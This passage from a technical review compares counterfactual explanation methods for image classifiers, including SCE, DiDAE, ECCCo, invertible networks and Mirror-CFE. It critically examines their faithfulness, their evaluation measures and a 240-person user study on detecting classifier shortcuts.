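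The two measures can rank methods very differently. Zeid and Bender repaired a hair-colour classifier that used gender as a shortcut. DiME had the lowest non-adversarial rate of the five methods, 19.5 percent, and the highest gain, 21.7. SCE had a rate of 98.9 percent and a gain of only 15.0. In their later paper on DiDAE, a faster method that edits a foundation model's features, Bender and colleagues describe measures such as the non-adversarial rate as "necessary but not sufficient" and put more weight on gain. DiME's result raises some doubt about whether a high rate is necessary for a useful set of edits.

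Gain also varies a great deal between experiments. The 2025 paper on CFKD tested the same four methods as the SCE paper, and the accuracies it reports can be converted into gains:

| Method | Square, SCE paper | Square, CFKD paper | Tagged faces, SCE paper | Tagged faces, CFKD paper | Camelyon17, SCE paper | Camelyon17, CFKD paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.8% | 57.6% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
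| DiME | 9.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 22.0% | −3.8% | −15.4% |
| FastDiME | −3.3% | 75.7% | 8.25% | 18.9% | 16.3% | −10.1% |
| SCE | 93.4% | 88.8% | 69.6% | 58.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |

SCE leads in every column, but its large advantage on tagged faces in one table shrinks to less than half a point over ACE in the other. FastDiME makes the Square classifier slightly worse in one table and removes three quarters of its errors in the other. The papers trained at least some of their classifiers differently, which may explain part of these differences, and neither table gives error bars. Rankings based on a single run deserve little confidence, apart from SCE's consistent first place. The same research group designed SCE, the measures and most of the experiments.

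Some of the gain is unrelated to the planted shortcut. When Bender and colleagues ran CFKD on data with no planted correlation, the classifier still improved. They suggest that the teacher was passing on knowledge about other, unknown shortcuts. A method can therefore produce some gain without revealing the tag or the background.

### The same images before and after repair

The most direct evidence that SCE's edits depend on the classifier is a visual comparison in the CFKD paper, where Bender and colleagues used SCE to edit the same images before and after repairing the classifier. In Square, SCE changed the background before the repair and the brightness of the square afterwards. Its edits shifted from the tag to the facial expression in the portraits, from make-up to hair colour in the hair-colour task, and from the size of the follicles to the inner layer of cells in the follicle images.

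The published work on DVCE and LDCE lacks this comparison. The two classifiers clearly differed on Square, since average accuracy over the four groups rose from 51.1 to 94.5 percent. If the edits had come mainly from the generator, they should have looked much the same for both classifiers.

The evidence still consists of selected examples. The repaired classifier had also trained on SCE's earlier edits, so it had learned to resist the changes that SCE used to make, which may have pushed the new edits towards other features. Training the second classifier on balanced data without counterfactual images would remove this doubt.

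## Editing the features of a foundation model and checking the flip afterwards

SCE takes about 50 seconds per edit because it passes gradients back through a diffusion model many times. Its sparsity step and its lock compare images pixel by pixel, so they do not separate overlapping features well, such as make-up and the apparent gender of a face. DiDAE (disentangled diffusion autoencoder) is meant to solve both problems by editing a list of features instead of pixels. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) described a first version in January, and Bender and colleagues extended it in October with a test of whether each edit had its intended effect.

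### How DiDAE makes an edit

A foundation model is a large network, trained on broad data, that people reuse for many tasks. DiDAE takes one, often CLIP, and keeps its weights fixed. The model turns an image into an embedding $z$, which for CLIP is a list of 768 numbers. A *feature dictionary* supplies directions $v_k$ in the space of embeddings, together with a way to read off the coefficient $c_k$, the amount of each feature in the image. An edit gives one coefficient a new value $c_k'$ and moves the embedding along the matching direction:

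$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\,v_k$$

A diffusion decoder, trained to generate images from their embeddings, then turns $z'$ into an image. To keep the rest of the picture unchanged, DiDAE first records the noise the decoder would need at each step to reproduce the original, then reuses it for the edit. The recorded noise should preserve pose, layout and texture, while the embedding determines the content. Bender and colleagues note that this division is not guaranteed.

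The target classifier plays a small role in this. DiDAE fits a linear probe $P(z) = w^\top z + b$ to the classifier's outputs, and the sign of $w^\top v_k$ determines whether to raise or lower the feature. DiDAE doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so it can't tailor invisible noise to the classifier's weights.

However, DiDAE could produce exactly the same edit of the mouth for two smile classifiers, one that uses the mouth and one that uses the eyes. The edit would flip only the prediction of the classifier that uses the mouth. A single DiDAE picture therefore shows what a feature looks like, and the evidence about the classifier is which edits flip its prediction.

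### The dictionary as a prior

Bender and colleagues build dictionaries in three ways. The supervised method uses labels such as "blond hair" and finds perpendicular directions whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible. Singular value decomposition (SVD) needs no labels and finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. A sparse autoencoder learns more directions than the embedding has dimensions and describes each image with only some of them.

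A dictionary is a strong prior because DiDAE can only target changes that the dictionary lists. In the main CelebA experiments, the supervised dictionary had two directions, one for blond hair and one for being male, so DiDAE would not have targeted glasses even if the classifier had relied on them. As with the region constraint in RCSB, though, a user can see what the prior rules out.

SVD ranks features that vary little among real images last, a bias like that of the covariance prior. Nothing in SVD makes it separate features the way people do, either. On the synthetic Square images, it found the brightness of the square and of the background, but it mixed the horizontal and vertical positions.

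Sparse autoencoders cover much more. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek trained the public dictionary that DiDAE uses for natural photographs, which has 6,144 directions, in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Their automatic procedure found valid names for only 140 concepts in one such dictionary. Most directions therefore lack a reliable description, and someone has to work out what they mean.

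### Edits that are too weak or change too much

Earlier fast methods, including TIME and LeapFactual, use one direction of change for each classifier. Bender and colleagues argue that these edits are often too weak to see, or else change hair colour, make-up and gender together. They tested one such method, the diffusion autoencoder (DAE), which moves the embedding straight towards the classifier's decision boundary.

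Both problems arise in a simple example. Suppose a classifier adds up hair colour, make-up and gender with a weight of 1 each, and the score has to rise by 1. The shortest edit changes every feature by a third of a unit. An edit to hair colour alone has to change it by a full unit, three times as much, so a person is more likely to notice the change.

The mixed edit is faithful in this example because the classifier uses all three features equally, but it doesn't show whether changing just one of them would have been enough to flip the prediction. Editing each feature separately shows this, provided that the decoder changes nothing else.

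### How far to move a feature

The workshop version used two rules. One flipped the sign of a coefficient, so that 2 became −2. The other moved the embedding until the probe's score had exactly the opposite value, which can require very large steps. If the score is −1 and the chosen feature has a weight of 0.05, the coefficient has to change by 40 to bring the score to 1.

The full paper compares fixed step sizes $l$ in the rule $c_k' = (1-l)\,c_k$, where $l=1$ sets a feature to zero and $l=2$ reverses its sign. In example edits of CelebA portraits, steps of 1 or less barely changed the picture. Steps of 5 or more moved the images off the data manifold, so they no longer looked like proper faces.

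Bender and colleagues replaced the fixed step with an adaptive limit. They record the lowest and highest value of each coefficient on a validation set, and every edit moves the coefficient to one of these two values. Suppose a feature ranges from −3 to 3 and the edit should lower it:

| Original coefficient | After $l=1$ | After $l=5$ | With the adaptive limit | Step size this amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
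| 2 | 0 | −8 | −3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 7 |

A step of 5 is far too large for the first image but acceptable for the second, so no fixed value suits both. The adaptive limit makes the edits easier to see, but it moves a feature to the maximum set by the data, even if a tenth of the distance would have flipped the classifier.

The limit also applies to each coefficient separately, so the combination can still be very unusual. For example, smile and make-up might have a correlation of 0.9, with both at 0 in an average face. Raising only the smile to 3 in that face stays within the limit, but the covariance penalty from the two-feature example is then 47. If make-up also rises to 2.7, the penalty is only 9. If the decoder's training data rarely included a strong smile without make-up, it may well add the make-up anyway.

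### When a flip counts

DiDAE can also search a whole dictionary for the features a classifier uses. Bender and colleagues call the flips that pass all the checks *verified flips*, and rank the directions by how many they have:

1. Fit the probe with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. The directions that keep a weight are the candidates.
2. For each image and candidate, calculate whether moving the coefficient to its limit would flip the probe. Skip the edit if it would not.
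3. Draw the edited image and run the real classifier on it. Discard the edit if the classifier's answer has not changed.
4. Encode the drawn image again. Count the flip only if the intended coefficient has moved in the requested direction.

These checks considerably changed the ranking of directions for a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" flipped the probe on 309 images, the second-highest number, but only 4 of those flips passed the remaining checks. For the direction that represents jets of water, 444 edits flipped the probe, 109 flipped the real classifier and 92 also passed the last check.

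The possible errors can be worked out from the procedure:

| What happens | Does the real classifier flip? | Does the intended feature move? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe misrepresents the classifier | No | Yes | Correctly discarded |
| The decoder draws a different change, which flips the classifier | Yes | No | Correctly discarded |
| The decoder adds a correlated detail, and only that detail matters | Yes | Yes | Wrongly counted |
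| The classifier uses the feature, but other evidence outweighs it | No | Yes | Wrongly discarded |

The third row shows the usual prior-driven change. If DiDAE increases make-up and the decoder also draws a smile, a classifier that uses only smiles will flip. Because the make-up coefficient has also risen, the flip is wrongly counted as evidence that the classifier uses make-up. The last check is also lenient because it tests only the direction in which the coefficient moves. If the decoder changed something unrelated instead of the requested feature, the coefficient could still move the right way by chance about half the time.

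On ImageNet, the decoder uses classifier-free guidance set to double the embedding's effect on the image, which makes such additions more likely. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that guidance of this kind on portraits also strengthens attributes that nobody asked to change.

Bender and colleagues used a stricter check in a different experiment, on synthetic Sparse Numbers images that each contain a handful of three-digit numbers. After removing one number, they encoded the edited image again and kept it only if exactly that number's feature had switched off. Applying the same rule to photographs would catch any added detail that has its own direction in the dictionary, though it would probably reject many edits.

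Decoding the same embedding into several images would also help show which details the decoder adds. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, used a diffusion decoder this way to find out what an embedding contains, attributing details that stay the same across images to the embedding and the rest to the decoder. DiDAE normally produces only one image per edit because it reuses recorded noise. With fresh noise for each image, additions that vary between images would stand out, as they do between repeated runs of DiME.

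Features can also be edited without a decoder. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a gender classifier directly on CLIP embeddings of CelebA portraits. Raising the single feature "bearded" or "glasses" moved the output towards male, and raising "blonde" moved it towards female. This approach rules out details added by a generator, but it only works for classifiers that take these embeddings as input, and an altered embedding may not correspond to any possible photograph.

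The error in the fourth row of the table is an omission, since a feature with no verified flips may still contribute to many decisions. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), blurring the image regions where selected features were active reduced an aircraft-type classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did, but suppressing the features themselves never changed its final answer. DiDAE can move two features at once, which helps if the classifier needs both, but testing every pair among 6,144 directions would mean trying almost 19 million combinations.

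### Freight cars, rail tracks and graffiti

The most detailed example is a linear classifier on DINOv3 features that separates freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet. Bender and colleagues used natural training images and didn't plant a shortcut in them. The dictionary and decoder use CLIP embeddings, so the classifier and the explanation don't share a foundation model.

The most active feature in these images is named "trains", which doesn't help tell two kinds of train car apart. In the ranking, only four of the 6,144 directions had any verified flips. The direction named "bin" came first, followed by "tracks" with 40 verified flips, and then graffiti.

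The names came from CLIP-Dissect, which takes the images that activate a feature most and picks the best-matching word from a list (*From Colors to Classes*, 2025). *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that the method favours abstract words, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". In the freight-car example, the pictures before and after each edit showed that the directions named "bin" and "travelling" change the body of the car. Both are legitimate evidence for the class, though this is hard to guess from the names.

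The pairs also corrected the interpretation of the "tracks" feature, which stands for a central view along receding rails, not for rails in general. Many of the edits rebuild the whole scene, often leaving no car, and the classifier labels the empty track "freight car".

This is weaker evidence for a shortcut than it seems, because the classifier has to label even an empty track as either a freight car or a passenger car. The edits also change the viewpoint, background and car together, so they don't show that the rails caused the flip. Photographs of freight and passenger cars taken from this viewpoint would be a better test.

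The evidence for graffiti is stronger because it includes real photographs. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) had already identified graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars. They searched a large photo collection for images that strongly activated the graffiti feature but contained no freight car, and found 179 that four ImageNet classifiers all labelled "freight car". Those classifiers chose among 1,000 classes, and no generator had altered the photographs. The study didn't include the DINOv3 classifier, but it makes the graffiti result much more credible.

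Bender and colleagues then repaired the classifier with CFKD, using the "tracks" edits as extra training images. The first author acted as the teacher and judged each direction from its before-and-after pairs. Average accuracy over the four groups (freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks) rose from 96.4 to 97.2 percent, a 21.6 percent reduction in error.

The improvement is tiny. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Each group counts for a quarter of the average, so correcting that one freight car would raise the average by 0.9 points, slightly more than the reported improvement. The result fits the claim that tracks are a shortcut, but it could also be chance.

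The fireboat classifier provides a clearer test because Bender and colleagues planted its shortcut, keeping only training images of fireboats with the water-jet feature active and lifeboats without it. The ranking put water jets first, and the repair raised average group accuracy from 95.5 to 98.1 percent. Accuracy improved most on images without a jet, as it should, rising from 93.4 to 98.1 percent, compared with 98.8 to 99.3 percent on images with one. But they had selected the training images with the same dictionary direction that the ranking later found. The experiment therefore shows that DiDAE can find a shortcut that its dictionary contains, but not how often a dictionary lacks the shortcut.

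### Comparison with SCE

The full paper compares DiDAE with SCE on three of the datasets with planted shortcuts. *Unbiasedness* is a revised version of the dominant rate that penalises changing the classifier's main feature too often as well as too rarely. The second column is the share of images on which an edit flipped both the classifier and its copy. Apart from speed, all values are percentages:

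| Dataset and method | Flips both | Diversity | Sparsity | Unbiasedness | Gain | Edits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, SCE | 92.1 | 73.3 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 90.6 | 0.02 |
| Square, DiDAE | 81.9 | 66.1 | 75.5 | 96.5 | 77.0 | 47.8 |
| Blond hair, SCE | 96.5 | 22.8 | 29.5 | 77.9 | 23.4 | 0.02 |
| Blond hair, DiDAE | 58.9 | 71.8 | 61.1 | 72.3 | 35.5 | 14.3 |
| Camelyon17, SCE | 43.0 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 76.4 | 22.2 | 0.02 |
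| Camelyon17, DiDAE | 58.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 35.0 | 0.35 |

SCE does better on Square, where the two features occupy different parts of the image. DiDAE has the higher gain on the other two datasets, but SCE scores better there on unbiasedness, the measure closest to faithfulness. The Camelyon17 comparison is uncertain because DiDAE's gain varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE had only one run.

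DiDAE's low flip rate for blond hair partly reflects the classifier, which relies about equally on hair colour and gender. When an edit changes only one of them, the other still favours the original class, and Bender and colleagues compare the outcome to a coin toss. SCE flips the classifier far more often, but in their randomly chosen examples it often did this by adding masks and textures to the faces. These edits did not count as adversarial in the non-adversarial rate, because the copy flipped too.

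DiDAE has an advantage of its own on this dataset, because the network that measures diversity, sparsity and unbiasedness was trained on the same attribute labels as DiDAE's dictionary. Bender and colleagues acknowledge this.

Gain depends heavily on the decoder. The workshop version recorded the noise with a simpler method that smoothed away fine detail. On the hair classifier, the simpler method gave a gain of 21.3 percent, compared with 32.7 percent for the exact method, and would have put DiDAE slightly behind SCE. On Square, the simpler method was better, with 88.6 percent against 79.2. Within each comparison, the classifier and dictionary were the same, so the differences come from how the decoder reproduces images.

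Bender and colleagues claim that DiDAE is up to 2,000 times as fast as earlier methods. From the measured rates, they calculate a factor of about 2,400 over SCE on Square and 17 on Camelyon17, where DiDAE needs a slower decoder. Bender and Morik had given a figure of up to 3,200. These figures exclude the time needed to train the decoder, but SCE also needs a trained diffusion model. The higher speed also makes it practical to sample each edit several times.

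### What the dictionary and the decoder leave out

DiDAE can edit only what the foundation model encodes. If the target classifier reacts to faint pixel noise that CLIP ignores, no direction in the dictionary represents that noise. The classifier that weights noise five times as heavily as the mouth would therefore appear to use only the mouth.

A single direction may also cover only part of a concept. Bender and colleagues tried to repair linear classifiers by deleting the shortcut's direction from the embedding. On the hair task, this gave a gain of 22.6 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for retraining on edited images. They conclude that foundation models store the same concept in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others in place. If so, an edit along one "make-up" direction could fail to flip a classifier that relies on another.

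The decoder has more trouble with varied photographs than with faces. On ImageNet, far fewer of the flips predicted by the probe remained after the decoder drew the image. Bender and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that portraits form one connected set, while photographs of trains fall into separate clusters that the decoder has to jump between.

The choice of directions depends partly on chance. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that retraining a sparse autoencoder on the vision model DINOv2 with a different random seed preserved only about half of the concepts. The paper proposed a more stable design, but *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traced its apparent stability to starting every run from the same dictionary. In the later paper's test on a language model, the new design converged more slowly than an ordinary sparse autoencoder when given random starting points.

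Bender and colleagues ranked freight-car features using one dictionary. With another dictionary, the "tracks" direction might split into separate directions for rails and for viewpoint, or disappear. Repeating the ranking with several independently trained dictionaries would show which of the four directions depend on the choice of dictionary.

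## Using the classifier itself as the prior: ECCCo, invertible networks and Mirror-CFE

DiDAE's results depend on a dictionary, a decoder and a foundation model, none of which is part of the target classifier. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) object to relying on such outside components. When a separate generator learns what realistic data look like, its edits can look convincing even if the classifier has learned nothing similar. They argue that a counterfactual should be faithful first, and plausible only to the extent that the classifier has learned plausible features.

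### Two definitions that mirror each other

Altmeyer and colleagues use "fidelity" only for whether an edit gets the target label, so every successful counterfactual has full fidelity. To show how weak this criterion is, they used three methods to edit a handwritten 9 so that a small network with over 90 percent accuracy would label it a 7. A plain search over pixels left the digit almost unchanged. A method by Schut and colleagues, which searches for confident predictions, produced what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the code space of a variational autoencoder, produced a much more plausible 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

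They therefore define plausibility and faithfulness by two distributions. For an edit $x'$ and a target class $y^+$:

$$\text{plausible: } x' \sim p(x \mid y^+), \qquad \text{faithful: } x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$$

The first is the true distribution of images in the target class, and the second is the distribution that the classifier, with weights $\theta$, has implicitly learned for that class. If the classifier has learned the data well, the two are close, and a faithful edit is also plausible.

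Neither definition refers to the original image. A typical 7 that looks nothing like the original 9 would satisfy both, although it would show little about why the network classified the original as a 9. A separate penalty has to keep the counterfactual close to the original.

### Reading a classifier as an energy function

An ordinary classifier doesn't produce images, so Altmeyer and colleagues borrow a reading from energy-based modelling. An energy function gives low values to typical images and high values to untypical ones, and the probability of an image is proportional to $e^{-E}$. They take the energy for a class to be the negative of the classifier's raw score $f_y(x)$ for it, before the scores become probabilities:

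$$E_\theta(x \mid y) = -f_y(x), \qquad p_\theta(x \mid y) \propto e^{f_y(x)}$$

To sample from this distribution, they start from random values and repeatedly step towards lower energy, adding a little noise $r_j$ each time:

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\phi}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \sigma r_j$$

The sampler runs for 500 steps with $\phi = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.01$. Exact sampling would need small steps and $\sigma = \sqrt{\phi}$, which is about 1.4 here. Choosing the two values separately is common because it is faster, but using this little noise has the same effect as multiplying the score in the exponent by 20,000. The samples therefore gather around the images with the highest scores. This is close to feature visualisation without a prior, which produced an unrecognisable "bell pepper".

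The energy reading also has a gap for ordinary classifiers. A softmax classifier computes its probabilities as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}.$$

Adding the same quantity $a(x)$ to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes every energy by $-a(x)$. Two classifiers can therefore assign the same probabilities to every image and still have quite different distributions $p_\theta(x \mid y)$. Ordinary training does not favor any particular $a(x)$, so an edit that is faithful by this definition depends partly on a quantity that has no effect on the classifier's decisions.

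A *joint energy model* (JEM) uses this freedom. It learns to classify while also learning to lower the energy of real images and raise the energy of its own samples. Altmeyer and colleagues show digits conditionally generated by an ensemble of five such models. The extra task lowers accuracy, much as robustness training does. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a single JEM reached 84 percent accuracy and an ordinary network 95 percent. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures, they reached 62 and 82 percent.

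### The search: energy and uncertainty

ECCCo (energy-constrained conformal counterfactuals) looks for the edit that minimises

$$L_{\text{class}}(x', y^+) + \lambda_1\, d(x', x) + \lambda_2\, E_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x').$$

The first two terms are the usual classification loss and distance from the original. The third penalizes the energy of the edit. The search doesn't need the sampler, because the weights are fixed and only the edit's energy changes. The samples are used afterwards to measure faithfulness.

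The last term penalises uncertainty using *conformal prediction*, which turns a classifier's single answer into a set of reasonable labels. For each of some labelled images not used in training, the method calculates 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. It then picks a cut-off that, say, 90 percent of these values stay below. If the cut-off is 0.7, the set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A digit with probabilities of 0.55 for "nine" and 0.40 for "seven" gets a set of two labels, while a clear seven with 0.95 gets one. The penalty $\Omega$ is a smooth version of the number of labels beyond a chosen limit of 0 or 1.

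A small set of labels does not guarantee a sensible image. When DVCE explained Swin without a helper, Swin gave the nearly unchanged ladybug image a score of 99 percent for "weevil". An image with such a high score would normally have a set of one label.

For the linear classifier with weights $(1, 5)$ for the mouth and faint pixel noise, the score rises fastest along $(1, 5)$ everywhere, so lowering the energy pulls the edit in the direction it would have taken anyway. With a squared distance penalty, the edit gets longer but stays proportional to the weights. ECCCo would not add make-up to a smile in this setting, but it would bring back the invisible noise. The energy of a linear classifier can also fall without limit, which is consistent with Altmeyer and colleagues' finding that ECCCo sometimes overshoots without proper regularisation.

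### Results on digits and house prices

On MNIST, Altmeyer and colleagues tested each method and network on ten rounds of 100 randomly chosen starting images. They measured unfaithfulness as the average structural dissimilarity between an edit and the classifier's own samples, and implausibility as the average structural dissimilarity between an edit and real images of the target class. Lower is better for both. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches only along the first principal components of the data, the directions in which real digits vary most.

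| Method | Simple network, unfaithfulness | Simple network, implausibility | LeNet-5, unfaithfulness | LeNet-5, implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 | 0.248 | 0.387 |
| ECCCo+ | 0.246 | 0.306 | 0.248 | 0.310 |
| REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| Schut | 0.247 | 0.303 | 0.250 | 0.289 |
| Pixel search | 0.247 | 0.344 | 0.249 | 0.335 |

ECCCo has the lowest unfaithfulness on the simple network, but it beats REVISE by only 2 percent. On LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 98 percent accuracy, the two methods' scores are equal to three decimals. The paper marks some of these differences as large because they exceed two standard deviations, but the standard deviations are close to zero. If the classifier's samples look like noise, every digit may be about equally far from them, which would explain why the scores are so close.

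The plausibility measure is not convincing either. Schut's edits score about as well as REVISE's on the simple network and better on LeNet-5, although the paper says one of Schut's edits looks like an adversarial example. Plain ECCCo scores worse than the pixel search on both networks.

ECCCo+ comes close to REVISE in plausibility, but its principal components are again a prior learned from data. Dropping the directions in which images vary least is a hard version of the covariance prior and can cause the same omissions. Altmeyer and colleagues found that ECCCo tended to be clearly more faithful without this restriction for vulnerable classifiers, such as the simple network. They attribute this to these classifiers' sensitivity to variation that the leading components leave out.

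They also judged by eye that ECCCo+ produced much better digits than REVISE. However, they add that REVISE, which used the same optimiser as ECCCo+, had given better results with larger steps.

The tests on tabular data for California house prices give better support to the idea that edits should be only as plausible as the model permits. For an ensemble of ordinary networks, ECCCo brought the edits closer to the model's samples than the plain search did (3.69 against 4.04) but moved them further from real examples (1.94 against 1.13). For an ensemble of JEMs, it reduced both distances, from 1.71 to 1.40 and from 0.99 to 0.69. REVISE, which uses a separate generator, scored 1.39 and 0.59 with these JEMs, so the generator did not reduce faithfulness when the classifier had also learned to model the data.

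### What an unreadable edit tells

One objection to ECCCo is that it may not produce usable edits for ordinary image classifiers, which make up the majority. If images sampled from a classifier look like noise, an edit that is faithful to that classifier will look like noise too.

Altmeyer and colleagues reply that where ECCCo's edits for ordinary networks remained implausible, the edits faithfully reflected what those networks had learned. A generator would have hidden this by making the edits look plausible. They hope users can tell trustworthy models from unreliable ones by how plausible ECCCo's edits are.

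The reply is right that an unreadable edit shows the classifier assigns high scores to images that mean nothing to people. But this is a fact about the classifier as a whole, and it holds for nearly every ordinary network, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a smile classifier uses the mouth or the make-up. It also doesn't show that the classifier is unreliable on ordinary portraits, since it was trained only to separate images, not to model them.

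The experiments don't test ECCCo on a classifier with a planted shortcut, which would be a more direct test of the method. For example, the classifier might rely on a copyright tag. If ECCCo's edits changed the tag, the method would be useful even where the rest of the edit was noise.

### Running the classifier backwards

Most classifiers discard detail as an image passes through their layers, so their final features aren't enough to reconstruct the image exactly. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, showed that a network can learn useful features without discarding detail, by building one in which every step has an exact inverse.

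An invertible classifier can draw its own counterfactuals. *ECINN* (2021) describes one way to do this with a classifier that has already been through training: convert the image to its internal representation, correct that representation towards the target class, and run the network in reverse. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, use a particularly simple version. Their network $\varphi$ turns an image into features $z = \varphi(x)$, and a linear classifier computes the score $w^\top z + b$. The counterfactual is

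$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The score changes by exactly $\alpha w^\top w$. The network has 687 layers, of which the classifier uses the first 641. Some layers remove half of their channels from the classification path, but the method stores the removed values and puts them back on the way to the image. One part of the training loss rewards correct classification, and another rewards features that follow a fixed distribution, which makes the reversed images look realistic.

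Because the network is invertible, passing $\tilde{x}$ through it again returns the intended code $z + \alpha w$, apart from rounding errors. DiDAE lacks this guarantee, so it has to re-encode each generated image to check whether the decoder made the requested change.

But exact inversion doesn't rule out additions. As with diffeomorphic counterfactuals, a small step changes the image by about $\alpha\, JJ^\top \nabla_x f$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian of the inverse network. The factor $JJ^\top$ still acts as a prior, although it comes from the classifier's own layers. If those layers have learned a correlation between smiles and make-up, the edit can include make-up that has no direct effect on the score. The method only works on classifiers built to be invertible, so it can't explain a ResNet50 that is already in use.

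### A study with 240 participants

Sixt and colleagues used this network to test whether counterfactuals help people find a classifier's biases. Participants in DVCE's user study had judged only how the pictures looked. Sixt and colleagues consider such tasks too easy, since people can recognise that an edit adds a smile without understanding the model.

They created pictures of two abstract animals called Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards. In a narrow middle range, where the position of the legs doesn't determine the class, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour provides extra information. The blocks are cubic for clear Peekies and round for clear Stretchies, but their shape is random in the ambiguous range, so it adds nothing to what the legs show. Background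 and posture are independent of the class.

Since the researchers could change one attribute at a time, they could measure what the trained network uses. In the table below, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the score change that a straight line in the attribute change explains. The last column gives the average change in each attribute along a counterfactual sequence, estimated by a second network:

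| Attribute | Changes that flip the prediction | Median change in score | $R^2$ | Change in the counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 | 0.662 |
| Colour of animal | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.440 |
| Shape of blocks | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.624 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.059 |

Changing the background shifts the score almost as much as changing the shape does, but not in a consistent direction, so Sixt and colleagues consider background and posture irrelevant.

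The counterfactuals changed the shape 1.4 times as much as the colour, although changing the colour moves the score about 1.5 times as much as changing the shape. The edits therefore overstate the shape's effect on the score, probably because shape correlates with leg position in most of the pictures, while colour does so mainly in the ambiguous range. This is the bias expected from $JJ^\top$, and it appears even without a separate generator.

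The study assigned 80 people to each of three kinds of explanation. The baseline group saw only a grid of 50 images, sorted by the network's predictions into five columns from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". The counterfactual group saw a grid of the same size in which each row gradually changed one animal from Peeky to Stretchy. The third group saw *concepts*, sets of pictures with highlighted regions that strongly activate a direction inside the network.

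All participants had an academic degree, watched three short tutorial videos and passed comprehension tests. They then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network and gave a reason. After excluding 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed serious misunderstandings, Sixt and colleagues analysed 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Attribute (correct answer) | Counterfactuals | Plain grid | Concepts |
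|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs (relevant) | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Shape of blocks (relevant) | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| All five | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

Concepts scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the plain grid (p = 0.44). They helped people notice the legs and the colour but made them more likely to say the background mattered. These differences on individual attributes were statistically significant, though Sixt and colleagues had not preregistered those comparisons.

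The written answers explain the result for colour. In the plain grid, every column contains real animals of both colours, and many participants expected a relevant attribute to fit every image. Most who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. A counterfactual row changes little else, so the shift from blue to red is easier to see.

The same clarity caused the errors about the background. The background changed by only about 5 percent of its range, but 21 participants noticed, and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant. Another 9 thought the change was too slight to matter. Participants could not tell from the counterfactuals whether the background affected the score. They could have checked if they had also been shown the score with the original background restored.

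The background change in this study was tiny, and the edits came from the classifier's own inverse. Diffusion methods can add make-up or replace a whole scene, so they might mislead more people, although their more realistic pictures could also make the relevant changes easier to spot. This question remains open because the study used abstract animals and collected yes-or-no answers, which could not show whether participants overrated the shape.

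In pilot studies, users considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, so asking whether they trusted a classifier would have been a poor substitute for asking what it uses. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one new method with the plain grid would cost about £1,400, which is little compared with the computing costs of many methods. Example images also did well in an earlier study they cite, where they helped people understand a network's internal activations more than feature visualisations did.

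### Mirror-CFE: the classifier's features and a trained decoder

*Looking in the mirror* presents Mirror-CFE, which brings part of this approach to ordinary classifiers. It plans the edit in the classifier's own feature space, just before the last layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat. Let $W_m$ be the difference between the weights of the target and source classes, and $b_m$ the difference between their biases. The method treats the boundary as a mirror and moves the features $z_s$ of the original image straight towards their reflection:

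$$z_k = z_s - 2k\,\frac{W_m^\top z_s + b_m}{\lVert W_m\rVert^2}\,W_m$$

At $k = 0.5$ the features lie on the boundary, and at $k = 1$ the two classes have swapped probabilities. (The published formula divides by the length of $W_m$ just once, so it gives a true reflection only if that length is 1.) With more than two classes, the method finds the reflection by numerical search. The steps so far use only the classifier.

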